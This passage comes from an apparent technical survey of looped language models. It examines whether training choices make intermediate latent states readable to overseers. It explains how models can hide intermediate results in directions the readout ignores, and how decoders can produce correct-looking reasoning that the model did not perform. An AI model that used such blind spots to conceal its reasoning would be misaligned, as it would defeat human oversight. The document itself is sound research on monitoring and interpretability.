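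Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found the same problem in ordinary language modeling. They trained models with up to eight iterations and weighted each iteration's loss with a learned gate, adding a penalty that favored early stopping. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For scale, their smallest model and one nine times larger differed by 0.24. When stopped after one iteration, models trained with a weak penalty were about 0.3 bits per byte worse than a baseline trained at random depths, while models trained with a penalty ten times stronger were about 0.06 better than the baseline. Ouro's $\beta$ is nearer the stronger setting, though its entropy term favors equal weights instead of early stopping.

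A loss can depend on the state from every iteration without making any of those states readable. Wu and colleagues also trained models whose output layers received only the weighted sum of the states, $\bar{h} = \sum_t q_t h^{(t)}$, so the loss constrained only the sum. With two equally weighted iterations, for example, the states $a + c$ and $a - c$ average to $a$ whatever $c$ is, so $c$ could make both unreadable. When Wu and colleagues decoded the last state alone, these models got 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte worse, while models trained with a separate loss for each iteration did not get worse.

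Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, report that Ouro's released code computes the training loss from a weighted mixture of the iterations' logits. A developer who fine-tuned Ouro with that code would be training the mixture, and the separate iterations could become less readable without any sign in the loss.

### Shared and separate heads

Ouro uses one head for all its iterations. Truong, Chang and colleagues argue for this choice, which they call DICE, in *Designing Training Objectives for Iterative Reasoning Agents*. It makes every intermediate state a valid output, a property they call "anytime decodability". They argue that applying the loss only at the final step gives the early steps noisy gradients and teaches models a fixed-length procedure that fails when run for longer. With a shared head and auxiliary losses along the whole sequence of states, their models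 extrapolated almost perfectly on running sums and solved 7.4 percentage points more mazes exactly. Stopping early made inference 6.6 times faster.

A shared head makes the iterations comparable, because the same vector decodes to the same prediction at every iteration. But it also restricts the model. In a carry loop like Ouro, the state that the head decodes is also the next iteration's only input, so it has to encode both the current prediction and whatever later iterations need.

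Separate heads relax this restriction. A full head for Ouro has $2{,}048 \times 49{,}152$ weights, about 100 million, so giving each of four iterations its own would add some 300 million to a model of 1.4 or 2.6 billion. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, used a cheaper version. They kept one matrix $W$ and gave each iteration its own final normalization:

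$$\text{logits}^{(t)} = W\big(g_t \odot \hat{h}^{(t)} + b_t\big).$$

Here $\hat{h}^{(t)}$ is the standardized state, $g_t$ rescales each of its components, and $b_t$ adds a fixed offset. The offset can raise or lower each token's score at a given iteration, but neither term can rotate the state, so the iterations must still use much the same coordinates.

A separate head resembles a tuned lens trained together with the model. The more flexible the head is, the less the state has to change to become decodable, and the more an observer needs the right decoder for each iteration.

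### Varying the number of iterations at random

Huginn has no per-iteration loss, but its training has a similar effect. Geiping and colleagues drew a random number of iterations $r$ at each step, ran the loop that many times and computed the usual loss at the end. If $\Lambda(r)$ is the probability of drawing $r$, the average loss at a position is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \Lambda}\big[\ell^{(r)}\big] = \sum_{r} \Lambda(r)\, \ell^{(r)}.$$

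This is a per-iteration loss whose weights are the sampling probabilities. Each training step computes only one of its terms, which takes less compute but makes the loss noisier. Huginn's core has no information about how many iterations remain, so the same parameters have to produce a decodable state wherever the loop ends. Geiping and colleagues tried giving the core its step number, but this interfered with another aim, which was for the model to reach the same final state from any random start.

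Huginn's sampling gives very little weight to early iterations. It draws $\tau$ from a normal distribution with mean $\log 32 - 1/8$ and standard deviation $1/2$, then sets $r$ to one plus a Poisson draw with mean $e^{\tau}$. By this formula, about 1.5% of draws are eight iterations or fewer, and fewer than one in 10,000 is a single iteration. This may partly explain why Huginn's predictions take 8 to 11 iterations to settle. Wu and colleagues saw the same weakness in their random-depth baseline, which averaged eight iterations and rarely trained at three or fewer. When they retrained it with shallower draws, its predictions at three iterations became nearly as good as those of a model that always ran about three.

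Two other features of Huginn limit how readable its states become. Geiping and colleagues backpropagate through only the last eight iterations, so in a run of 32 the loss has no direct effect on the first 24 states. The loss also reaches the states only through the coda, so training at random depths produces states that the coda can decode but the plain logit lens may not.

Training with a random number of iterations also doesn't reliably produce answers in earlier iterations. Massoli and colleagues compared small models trained this way with small models trained with six iterations on every batch. The models had to follow chains of stored facts, such as a person's employer, then that employer's city. On chains of two to six facts, the random-depth models reached 80% accuracy at most one iteration earlier than the fixed-depth models. On chains of 11 to 13, they reached it up to one iteration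 later. In the released random-depth model, earlier links of the chain also became harder to decode as later ones appeared, while in the fixed-depth model they remained decodable. Training a model to answer after any iteration may make it less likely to retain intermediate steps, although the two released models also differed in the length of their training chains.

LoopFormer is another way to train for several depths, but it does less for readability. Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, give the repeated block two extra inputs at each iteration: how far through the run it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how large a step to take. Every training batch runs the full $L$ iterations and also a randomly chosen shorter route of $S$ iterations. The loss is

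$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_L + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_S + 0.1\,\big\lVert \mathrm{stopgrad}(h^{(L)}) - h^{(S)} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_L$ and $\mathcal{L}_S$ are the next-token losses at the end of each route. The last term pulls the short route's final state toward the full route's, and "stopgrad" means that only the short route adjusts. The head decodes nothing but the end of a route, and the block's extra inputs differ between a last step and an intermediate one. The fourth state of an eight-iteration run therefore never passes through the head in training. A user can choose a four-iteration run and get a good prediction, but an overseer of an eight-iteration run has no assurance that its halfway state is readable.

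### When stored facts become readable

Training on every iteration might only translate what the states already contain, or it might change when the model computes it. Massoli and colleagues tested this with facts that models had memorized. They trained looped models on invented biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They then measured how much each state revealed about an attribute:

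$$M(t) = \log_2 K - \mathrm{CE}(t),$$

where $K$ is the number of possible values and $\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is the decoder's loss in bits after iteration $t$. Guessing uniformly scores 0, a perfect decoder scores $\log_2 K$, and a confidently wrong one scores below zero.

When the loss was applied only to the final iteration, facts became readable gradually, and more slowly in models that had memorized more. A tuned lens fitted to the correct answers reached 95% of its final score after 2.0 of four iterations with 20,000 people in the training data, 3.0 with 50,000 and 3.8 with 100,000. Models with eight iterations took nearly twice as many, so they spread the same recall over more iterations. The lens did worse than uniform guessing on people absent from the model's training, so the facts came from the model, not the lens.

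Massoli and colleagues then trained matched models in eight configurations, with repeated blocks of 8 to 20 layers, using the uniform per-iteration loss and a separate normalization for each iteration. In all eight, the model's own head recovered 8.89 to 8.90 bits per attribute after the first iteration, within 0.02 bits of its final score. The matching final-only models scored between −94.1 and −1.2 bits at that point with their own heads, and between −0.6 and 5.3 with the lens. At the last iteration the two groups differed by less than 0.011 bits, so making earlier iterations readable had almost no effect on these models' final scores. Massoli and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They also changed the loss and the normalizations together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

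The low lens scores suggest that the loss changed the model's computation as well as the format of its states. If the final-only models had already retrieved the facts in the first iteration but stored them in another format, a fitted lens should have recovered more of them. In the two 100,000-person configurations that Massoli and colleagues examined further, the states also began to group by the correct answer much earlier under the per-iteration loss, so the model had moved its recall into the first iteration.

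This is a mixed result for an overseer, because the answer appears early but the ends of the iterations no longer show any of the lookup. Under the final-only loss, an overseer with a suitable lens could watch the answer emerge over several iterations. Recalling one fact is easy enough to fit into a single iteration, but a problem that needs more sequential steps than an iteration has layers can't be solved in one iteration, whatever the loss.

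### A running guess at the next token

Even when the work extends over several iterations, this kind of training doesn't make the head show the intermediate steps, because every iteration has the same target, the next token of the text. If the text answers the earlier question, "What is (9 + 8) × 2 − 4?", with 30, the target is 30 after every iteration. A model that had only computed 17 so far, and whose head gave 17 a probability of 0.9 and 30 a probability of 0.05, would have a loss of $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ at that iteration. It could lower that loss by storing the 17 in a form the head doesn't decode and spreading the head's probability over plausible answers.

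The per-iteration loss therefore favors states that decode into the model's best current guess at the output, and it penalizes an intermediate result that becomes the top-ranked token. The decoded tokens show when the guess changed but not why. Wang and Reid did find "Italy" in Ouro's states before the currency appeared, but they found it in the middle layers, using a purpose-built lens.

Wrong guesses can still be informative. If an iteration decodes to an answer that would be right if part of the question were left out, an observer learns something about what the model had taken into account by then. But the observer has to interpret the guess, and most tokens in ordinary text offer little to interpret.

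Whether a readout follows the steps of a task can also depend on the random seed. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tracks the position decoded from small looped models as they trace paths around a cycle of ten nodes. In four of nine models that differed only in random seed, the most common decoded position advanced one node at a time. In the other five, it stayed still during some iterations and jumped by as many as eight nodes during others.

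A developer can keep the head on every iteration and change the training target. *LoopMTP* (2026) aligns each iteration's output with the embeddings of tokens further ahead in the text, instead of training every iteration to predict the next token. The resulting states should contain more information about upcoming words, so an observer might be able to read part of a sentence before the model outputs it. That text is still future output, however, and may not include any of the reasoning behind it.

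### What the extra losses cost

Estimates of how much this training worsens the model's predictions vary. Ciccone and colleagues tested a three-layer block repeated eight times and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A simple early-exit loss raised perplexity at full depth from 10.91 to 11.60, and from 10.38 to 10.70 in a version whose block received the iteration number. In the version without the iteration number, average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language tasks was 42.9% both with and without the extra loss. LoopFormer avoided this increase in perplexity, scoring 10.28, but it doesn't train the intermediate states of a full run.

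Wu and colleagues found a smaller drop in performance. At full depth, 140-million-parameter models with a separate loss for each iteration matched those trained on the mixture. Models with separate losses were 0.011 bits per byte worse at 370 million parameters and 0.004 worse at 770 million. The 0.004 difference is within the variation Wu and colleagues saw from running the same model on different hardware.

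The difference may come from the amount of computation in each iteration. A per-iteration loss requires every pass to end with a complete prediction, which is harder for three layers than for Ouro's 24 or 48. If so, training the head on every iteration is easiest for models that loop a deep block a few times, but these models also do the most hidden computation between readings. No experiment here varies the block's size while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is a conjecture.

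Ciccone and colleagues also noticed that simple early-exit training leaves the later states stagnant, so extra iterations add little. Sharma and Vu found a specific way this can happen.

### The readout blind spot

A state is a vector, so it has a direction and a length. Sharma and Vu write it as $h = su$, where $s$ is its scale (the root mean square of its components) and $u$ is the same vector rescaled to have scale 1. The normalization before the language head divides by $s$. For any positive number $\alpha$, the head therefore gives the same output for $\alpha h$ as for $h$, and the loss is the same too:

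$$\ell(\alpha h) = \ell(h).$$

The left side doesn't change as $\alpha$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero. At $\alpha = 1$ the chain rule gives

$$\langle \nabla_h \ell,\, h \rangle = 0.$$

The gradient has no component along $h$. The loss can turn the state but can't directly lengthen or shorten it. (Real normalizations add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the component isn't exactly zero, but it is negligible for long vectors.)

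The loop does carry the scale forward. In the common design, each layer normalizes its input, computes an update and adds it to the original, unnormalized vector. One iteration then acts on the state as

$$su \;\longmapsto\; su + b(u),$$

where the update $b(u)$ depends only on the direction, at least to a good approximation. Split $b$ into a part along $u$, of size $a$, and a part $b_\perp$ at right angles to it. When $s$ is large, the new scale and direction are approximately

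$$s' \approx s + a, \qquad u' \approx u + \frac{b_\perp}{s}.$$

If $a$ is positive at every iteration, the state keeps growing, and no loss computed through a normalized head directly penalizes the growth. Sharma and Vu call this a readout blind spot. The derivation doesn't prove that states will grow, because the model learns the sign of $a$. Losses at later iterations could restrain the scale indirectly, since the scale affects how much the state's direction changes afterward, but that influence shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/s$.

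Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 million and 129 million parameters on Wikipedia text, repeating the full stack of 8 or 12 layers four times. They removed the normalization that Ouro applies between iterations so that the scale could accumulate. Some versions had a "raw" head without normalization. Others kept the normalized head and added a penalty on the scale, $0.01 \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t^2$. The norm in the table is the length of the final state, averaged over tokens.

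| Loss | Head | Norm, 44M | Perplexity, 44M | Norm, 129M | Perplexity, 129M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final only | Normalized | 5,674 | 5.40 | 5,997 | 4.88 |
| Final only | Raw | 15 | 5.30 | 24 | 4.92 |
| Final only, with penalty | Normalized | 21 | 5.28 | 27 | 4.81 |
| Per iteration | Normalized | 39,207 | 6.04 | 56,051 | 5.35 |
| Per iteration | Raw | 44 | 5.38 | 77 | 4.92 |
| Per iteration, with penalty | Normalized | 17 | 5.44 | 22 | 4.91 |

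With a normalized head, training on every iteration made the norms grow much more and raised perplexity from 5.40 to 6.04 in the smaller model. Either remedy brought the norms down to double digits and recovered most of the lost quality. With the penalty, the per-iteration model reached 5.44, close to the plain final-only model's 5.40. Compared with a final-only model that also has the penalty, its perplexity is higher by 0.16 at 44 million parameters and 0.10 at 129 million, or about 3% and 2%. This second comparison seems the fairer estimate of how much readability itself raises perplexity here.

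Without per-iteration losses, the head predicted text very poorly from the early states. On a shorter test text, the 129-million-parameter model with a normalized head and a loss on only the final iteration had a perplexity of 250 after one iteration, compared with 4.66 after four. The smaller model's perplexity after one iteration exceeded a billion.

The formula for $u'$ explains why the later iterations of the drifting models have almost no effect. The head's output depends only on the state's direction, and each update turns that direction by about $b_\perp / s$. An update of size 5 turns a state of scale 10 substantially, but a state of scale 1,000 by only half a percent. On the same test text, the smaller model with per-iteration losses and a normalized head had a perplexity of 5.58 after one iteration and 5.59 after four. With the scale penalty, the later iterations improved predictions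 again, and perplexity fell from 5.22 to 5.00.

In the drifting model, the later iterations can barely change the head's output. An observer could easily miss this, because the head gives a sensible token after every iteration and the tokens agree, which looks like an early answer that later iterations confirm. Ordinary measures of efficiency would also mislead. When Sharma and Vu applied a stopping rule based on the head's confidence, the drifting models appeared to have the largest speedup because they always stopped after the first iteration.

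The growing scale could carry information that does not appear in the head's output. Sharma and Vu tested this by resetting each state, after every later iteration, to the scale it had after the first. The loss rose by less than 0.001 in the models with normalized heads, so these models made almost no use of the growth, which was a side effect of training.

Ouro and Huginn avoid this problem because they normalize the state at the end of each iteration. Ouro's learned weights alone would not have prevented it. When Sharma and Vu applied a similar weighting to their small models without that normalization, the norms still reached 6,470 and 4,710.

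Normalizing between iterations doesn't guarantee that the later ones help, either. Sharma and Vu also trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models of Ouro's design, and in both the loss changed by less than 0.01 between two and four iterations. These models had trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 7.7 trillion for Ouro, which may have been too few for them to benefit from more iterations. Still, drifting scale can't be the only reason that later iterations stagnate.

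### What else the head leaves out

The same reasoning applies beyond scale: a loss directly controls only those properties of a state that affect the head's output. Let $v$ be a small change to the normalized state. To first order, it changes the loss by

$$(p - y) \cdot (Wv),$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. If $Wv$ is close to zero, the head barely responds to the change, and the loss barely responds either. The same holds if $v$ raises every logit by the same amount, since the entries of $p - y$ sum to zero. In such directions, the head term of the gradient does almost nothing to a state.

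The later iterations, however, can respond strongly to those directions, and their losses train the model to put useful information there. Model B in the earlier example does this by keeping 18 and 16 in parts of the state that barely affect the head's output. A per-iteration loss would not discourage this and might even encourage it, because any intermediate result that affected the head's output would lower the probability of the correct token.

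In Massoli and colleagues' final-only models, the head decoded the answers almost perfectly from a small share of the variation among states. At the last iteration, after correction for chance, differences between the correct answers accounted for 5–17% of that variation, and differences between the people in question accounted for 66–76%.

A developer can penalize a growing scale because scale is a single number computed from the state. The same approach doesn't work for the hidden 18 and 16, because the developer doesn't know in advance which directions will encode them, or whether the model will compute them at all.

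## Training latent states on written reasoning steps

To make the language head show 17 after the first iteration, a developer can use 17 as that iteration's training target. Such targets come from a reference chain of thought, a written solution supplied with each training question. With these targets, showing an intermediate result lowers the loss, whereas the next-token per-iteration loss penalizes it.

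Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, did this with a method called RELAY, which matches each iteration of a looped model to one line of a written calculation. Given "(9 + 8) × 2 − 4 =", such a model would learn to show "17 × 2 − 4 =" after the first iteration, "34 − 4 =" after the second and "30" after the third. It can show a whole line at once because it holds a state at every token of the question. Lines get shorter as the calculation proceeds, so Yu and colleagues align them to the right and leave nearly all the unused positions out of the loss:

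$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{head}(h^{(t)}),\ \mathrm{line}_t\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the target tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$ is the loss on the final answer.

Yu and colleagues trained three-layer models on arithmetic, on the edit distance between two strings, and on finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. On problems longer than any in training, models with the step loss did better than looped models trained on answers alone. On a set of 11-step subsequence problems, most decoded tokens were close to 100% accurate. Making the states readable therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but the setting was favorable. Every problem had a known procedure, and Yu and colleagues set the number of iterations to match each problem's length. Their looped models also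 let each position attend to later ones, which a model that generates text from left to right can't do.

### How LOTUS assigns steps to positions

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, drop the rule of one step per iteration and give each reasoning step its own positions instead. Their method, LOTUS, turns an ordinary language model into a looped one by fine-tuning. It inserts $K$ blocks of $c$ placeholder positions between the question $Q$ and the answer $A$:

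$$\big[\,Q,\ \text{start},\ \underbrace{\text{lat},\dots,\text{lat}}_{\text{block } 1},\ \dots,\ \underbrace{\text{lat},\dots,\text{lat}}_{\text{block } K},\ \text{end},\ A\,\big].$$

Block $i$ is reserved for the $i$-th reasoning step, and position $j$ in that block is reserved for the step's $j$-th token. The larger models have six blocks of 25 positions, or 150 latent positions in all.

The model first processes the question once and stores the result, so that the latent positions can attend to it. It then runs its full stack of layers, $f$, over the latent positions again and again:

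$$h^{(0)} = f(E \mid Q), \qquad h^{(t)} = f\big(E + h^{(t-1)} \mid Q\big), \quad t = 1, \dots, R.$$

$E$ holds the learned placeholder embeddings, and $R$ is usually six. The iterations run in sequence, but each one updates all 150 positions in parallel. The question is available at every iteration, as in a re-read loop, but here it enters through attention.

After the last iteration, the language head reads every latent position, and the step loss compares each reading with the token $T_{i,j}$ that the reference chain has at that place:

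$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{head}(h^{(R)}_{i,j}),\ T_{i,j}\big).$$

$N$ is the number of reference tokens. When a step is shorter than its block, the leftover positions have no target and don't contribute to the loss. Finally, the model processes the answer in one ordinary pass that attends to the finished latent states, with the usual next-token loss on the answer. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$.

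Fan and colleagues introduce the latent blocks gradually, starting with a model that already writes out its reasoning. In each later epoch (a pass through the training data), they replace one more written step with a latent block and add one more iteration, until all six blocks are in use.

The model computes the answer from the vectors and never receives the decoded steps as input, so decoding them does not affect its computation. LOTUS therefore has the same opaque serial depth as it would without the readout. The step loss also applies only after the final iteration, so the states after earlier iterations may be unreadable.

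### Accuracy and speed

Fan and colleagues trained on 385,000 grade-school math problems whose reference steps are short equations. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and average accuracy on three other sets of math word problems.

| Base model | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, written reasoning | GSM8K, LOTUS | Other sets, written reasoning | Other sets, LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 19.1 | 42.7 | 44.1 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
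| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 58.4 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 63.9 |

At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS scores 1.5 points below written reasoning on GSM8K. Its lead on the other sets comes mostly from SVAMP, a set of simple problems with varied wording, where it scores 75.7%, compared with 71.0% for written reasoning. On GSM-Hard, which has larger numbers, it scores a point lower than written reasoning.

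LOTUS is faster than written reasoning because it doesn't produce its reasoning one token at a time. The 3B model's reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds per question, compared with 339 for written equations, a speed-up of 2.5 times. The speed-up was 2.1 times when the time to read the question and write the answer was included. When the reference steps were full sentences, written reasoning took 964 milliseconds and LOTUS took 141, with almost equal accuracy (68.4% and 68.1%). Fan and colleagues report this as a speed-up of 6.9 times. They measured one question at a time on a single graphics processor, where extra parallel work adds almost no time. On a busy server, 150 extra positions per question would probably add more.

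### What the looping and the step loss contribute

Without the step loss, the 3B model reached 63.3% on GSM8K, so training on reference steps added 6.7 points. A developer who had already decided to use latent reasoning would gain accuracy by making it readable. Applying the loss during the loop instead of at its end gave 68.2%, so getting readings at earlier iterations lowered accuracy by about two points here.

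Fan and colleagues didn't train a version without looping. Accuracy was 14.6% when they trained with two iterations, the fewest they tried, 23.2% with three, 52.6% with four, 68.1% with five and 70.0% with six. The two- and three-iteration models did worse than the 38.3% that the same base model gets by answering directly, so they probably failed to learn the method at all, and the comparison may exaggerate how much depth the problems require. The finished six-iteration model does depend on the looped computation for its answers, since its accuracy was only 22.7% when stopped after one iteration and 55.0% after three.

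Accuracy also depended on the width of the blocks, rising from 49.7% with one latent position per step to 67.5% with five. A single vector seems too small to hold a step that the head must decode token by token.

### What the language head recovers

On the GSM8K test questions, the head's top token at a latent position matched the reference 70.9% of the time, and the reference token was among the top five 85.8% of the time. These rates are per token and include punctuation as well as numbers, so they don't measure how often an observer could read a whole solution without error. If errors were independent, a chain of ten tokens would be entirely correct only about 3% of the time. Errors are surely not independent, but one wrong digit in a chain may still mislead a reader.

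One test question asks what Janet earns if her ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses three and then four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The reference solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The first three blocks of LOTUS decode to 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, a valid solution in a different order, followed by repeated digits. The fourth block contains "18\*2=18", which is false, but the model still correctly answers 18. An observer has to know where the solution ends, because the text after it is filler.

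The readout is less helpful when the model fails. On a question about vacuum cleaner sales, Fan and colleagues found the correct sequence 5, 10, 12, 18 in the last block, but the model answered 30. They describe the readouts as diagnostic projections and note that the model can answer correctly even when a readout is noisy.

Part of the difficulty is that the step loss scores each position separately. It trains the model toward

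$$p(T \mid Q) = \prod_{i,j} p(T_{i,j} \mid Q),$$

without conditioning a token on the tokens before it. Suppose half the reference solutions to the bracket problem begin with 9 + 8 = 17 and half with 9 × 2 = 18. The best the head can do is to split its probability between "+" and "×" at the second position and, independently, between 17 and 18 at the last. Nothing in the readout then shows which operator belongs with which result. Fan and colleagues argue that the latent states can still be coherent, because the model computes them jointly and the answer loss favors combinations that lead to the right answer. That may be true of the computation, but an observer sees only the separate distributions.

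The head can display more than one solution at once. Fan and colleagues took 341 training questions that had a second valid solution absent from the training data. Of the numbers that occurred only in the second solution, 64.0% were among the head's top five tokens at some latent position. In a question about a bus driver's weekly distance, the reference solution adds up the hours and then multiplies by the speed, while the alternative starts from daily distances of 24 and 18 kilometers. The head gave 24 a probability of 0.77 at one position and 18 a probability of 0.14 at another. This is evidence that the model doesn't just reproduce a memorized chain. But both solutions give 108, and the readout isn't enough to tell which of them, if either, the model used.

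With the answer loss alone, the head's top token matched the reference at 9.4% of positions. With the step loss alone, it matched at only 9.1%, which is puzzling because the step loss trains exactly this match. Fan and colleagues attribute the low match rate to the absence of the answer loss, which connects the blocks, but a failed training run seems at least as likely.

The answer-only result matters more for oversight because that model solved 63.3% of the problems while the head showed almost nothing of the reference solution. The full LOTUS model could still perform a similar computation and produce the readable steps alongside it, as in model B.

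Some readable content appears even without a step loss. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI, a related method that trains a model's continuous thoughts to reproduce one hidden state of a model that writes its reasoning. They searched the top ten tokens at each thought for a complete reference solution and found one in up to 65–93% of correctly answered math problems, depending on the model. But the search needs the solution in advance, and it can pick whichever of the ten tokens fits. The step loss makes the right token rank first, in order, so that someone who doesn't have the solution can read the steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that on two sets of logic puzzles these models almost always gave the same answer with no latent thoughts, so a readable thought would not have explained the answer.

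### Rebuilding the reasoning with a decoder

A language head can read only one token from each state. A developer can instead train a second language model to turn a state into a full sentence or equation. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, do this for continuous thoughts. Their decoder, a model of the same design as the one that reasons, receives a single thought $z_k$ and must write the $k$-th reference step $s_k$:

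$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k} \log p_{\text{dec}}(s_k \mid z_k).$$

The gradient passes through the decoder into the thought, so the reasoning model learns to produce thoughts that the decoder can turn into the written steps. After training, the model can answer without the decoder, but an observer can keep the decoder to read the thoughts.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to make training stable. When they gave Coconut five thoughts, its accuracy collapsed to 12.5%. The thoughts became nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, without the operators that connect them. With the decoder loss, Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 rose from 36.6% to 44.8%, and training remained stable with 8 or 16 thoughts. CODI gained less. Fan and colleagues list 62.3% accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter CODI model with this decoder, well below LOTUS.

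Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, use the same model for both jobs. Their method, SELR, works in two passes. In the first, the model reads the question, produces six continuous thoughts and gives its answer. In the second, it receives those thoughts with an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode, but without the question. Training adds the two losses:

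$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\log p(A \mid Q, z_{1:6}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\log p(S \mid \text{instruction}, z_{1:6}),$$

where $S$ is the whole reference chain. In the version that worked best on math problems, an earlier stage of training has the model rebuild one step from one thought, with more weight on later steps.

SELR was much less accurate than written reasoning on GSM8K, where a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 42.5% with SELR and 64.1% after fine-tuning to write its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of tokens, since the written solutions average over 150 tokens and SELR uses six thoughts. When they cut the written reasoning off after six tokens, accuracy fell to 10.3%, though this isn't a fair test of a model trained to write at length. The size of SELR's state probably does matter, since LOTUS with one position per step also has six latent positions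 and also fell about 22 points short of written reasoning.

The reconstruction loss itself didn't reduce accuracy. In the simpler one-stage version, removing it lowered the GSM8K score from 35.0% to 34.0%.

### Reconstruction in a recurrent-depth model

Zhao and colleagues built SELR for continuous thoughts. To apply it to a recurrent-depth model, a developer would first have to decide which states to give the decoder. The states at the question's positions are a poor choice because they started as embeddings of its words, so using them would be nearly the same as showing the decoder the question. Using the last position alone, or extra positions like those in LOTUS, would be safer.

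A re-read loop such as Huginn can recompute the prompt's content at each iteration, so its state doesn't need to carry the prompt's names and numbers forward. A decoder that can't see the prompt can get them only from the state, so the reconstruction loss would push the model to store them there. A carry loop has to store them anyway. If the same looped model also does the decoding, it runs all its iterations for every word of the explanation, which slows training and gives the decoder more computation to work out the steps itself.

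In the closest experiment, Fan and colleagues replaced the language head's step loss in LOTUS with a full-size decoder. The decoder read the first block after the first iteration, the second block after the second, and so on. This variant matched ordinary LOTUS at 3 billion parameters, scoring 69.9%, but did worse in smaller models, scoring 35.5% on GPT-2. When the decoder instead read all the blocks at the end, the 3B score fell to 68.4%. A decoder can therefore work with looped states, though smaller decoders were unstable in training.

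### The dependence on reference chains

All of these methods need a written solution for every training question, so the looped model can't learn from ordinary text, at least during the stage of training that uses step supervision. Written solutions are easier to get for math, since GPT-4 generated most of the ones in this training set and a program can check the answers, but many other tasks have no agreed sequence of steps. Fan and colleagues tested LOTUS only on math. Six blocks cover 99% of their examples, and the model has to write out the rest of any longer solution.

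Developers also have to choose how much each written step covers. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proposes supervising only selected states at the boundaries between stretches of latent computation, so that the model needn't write out every internal step. An overseer would then be able to read only those states, not the computation between them.

Tying the states to text may also limit the model. Reference solutions consist of steps a person could follow, and a looped model might have a better method that doesn't go through those steps. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) avoids this constraint by training a looped model on 64 vectors that jointly summarize a whole reasoning trace, with no vector assigned to a particular word or step. On four coding tests, the model averaged 63.6%, compared with 63.2% for written reasoning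 and 62.7% for fine-tuning on answers alone. Because reasoning made so little difference to the scores, these tests can't settle which targets are better. They do show that a developer interested only in speed and accuracy has an alternative to readable targets.

A more serious problem is that the step loss trains the decoder to produce the reference chain, which is a correct solution, even when the model's latent reasoning has failed on that question. The decoder thus learns to write correct reasoning from states that led to wrong answers, and it has no training examples of text that describes a mistake. An overseer most needs accurate text when the model's reasoning goes wrong.

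### When the decoder supplies the reasoning

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which SELR's decoded reasoning is correct but the model's answer is wrong. Tom sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the question is how long the return takes. The decoded steps are 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5, but the model answered 2.

One plausible explanation is that the thoughts stored the numbers from the question and the decoder did the arithmetic. The decoder writes its steps in order, and each one helps it with the next. The same base model solves 64% of GSM8K when trained to reason in written steps, compared with 42% for SELR's latent reasoning. The decoder could therefore solve many problems that the latent reasoning gets wrong, provided the thoughts contain the information in the question. Decoding one step at a time leaves the decoder less room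 to do this, but a decoder that finds 3, "×" and 10 in a state can still write 30 whether or not the state contains 30.

Decoders also add details. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) reports a decoder that sometimes wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters" while getting the mathematics right. The paper treats these errors as inconsequential, which they are for arithmetic, but a wrong name could matter a great deal in a report on what an AI agent intends to do. Readers can't tell from fluent text which words came from the state and which the decoder added.

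*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested language models that answer questions about the internal vectors of another, ordinary language model. A decoder fine-tuned for this task answered 64% of factual questions correctly when given the vectors from a whole prompt. Its base model also scored 64% when given the prompt's text and no vectors, so scores on this benchmark can't be evidence that the decoder had learned anything about the other model's knowledge. When the decoder had stored facts that the other model lacked, it often used them in its answers.

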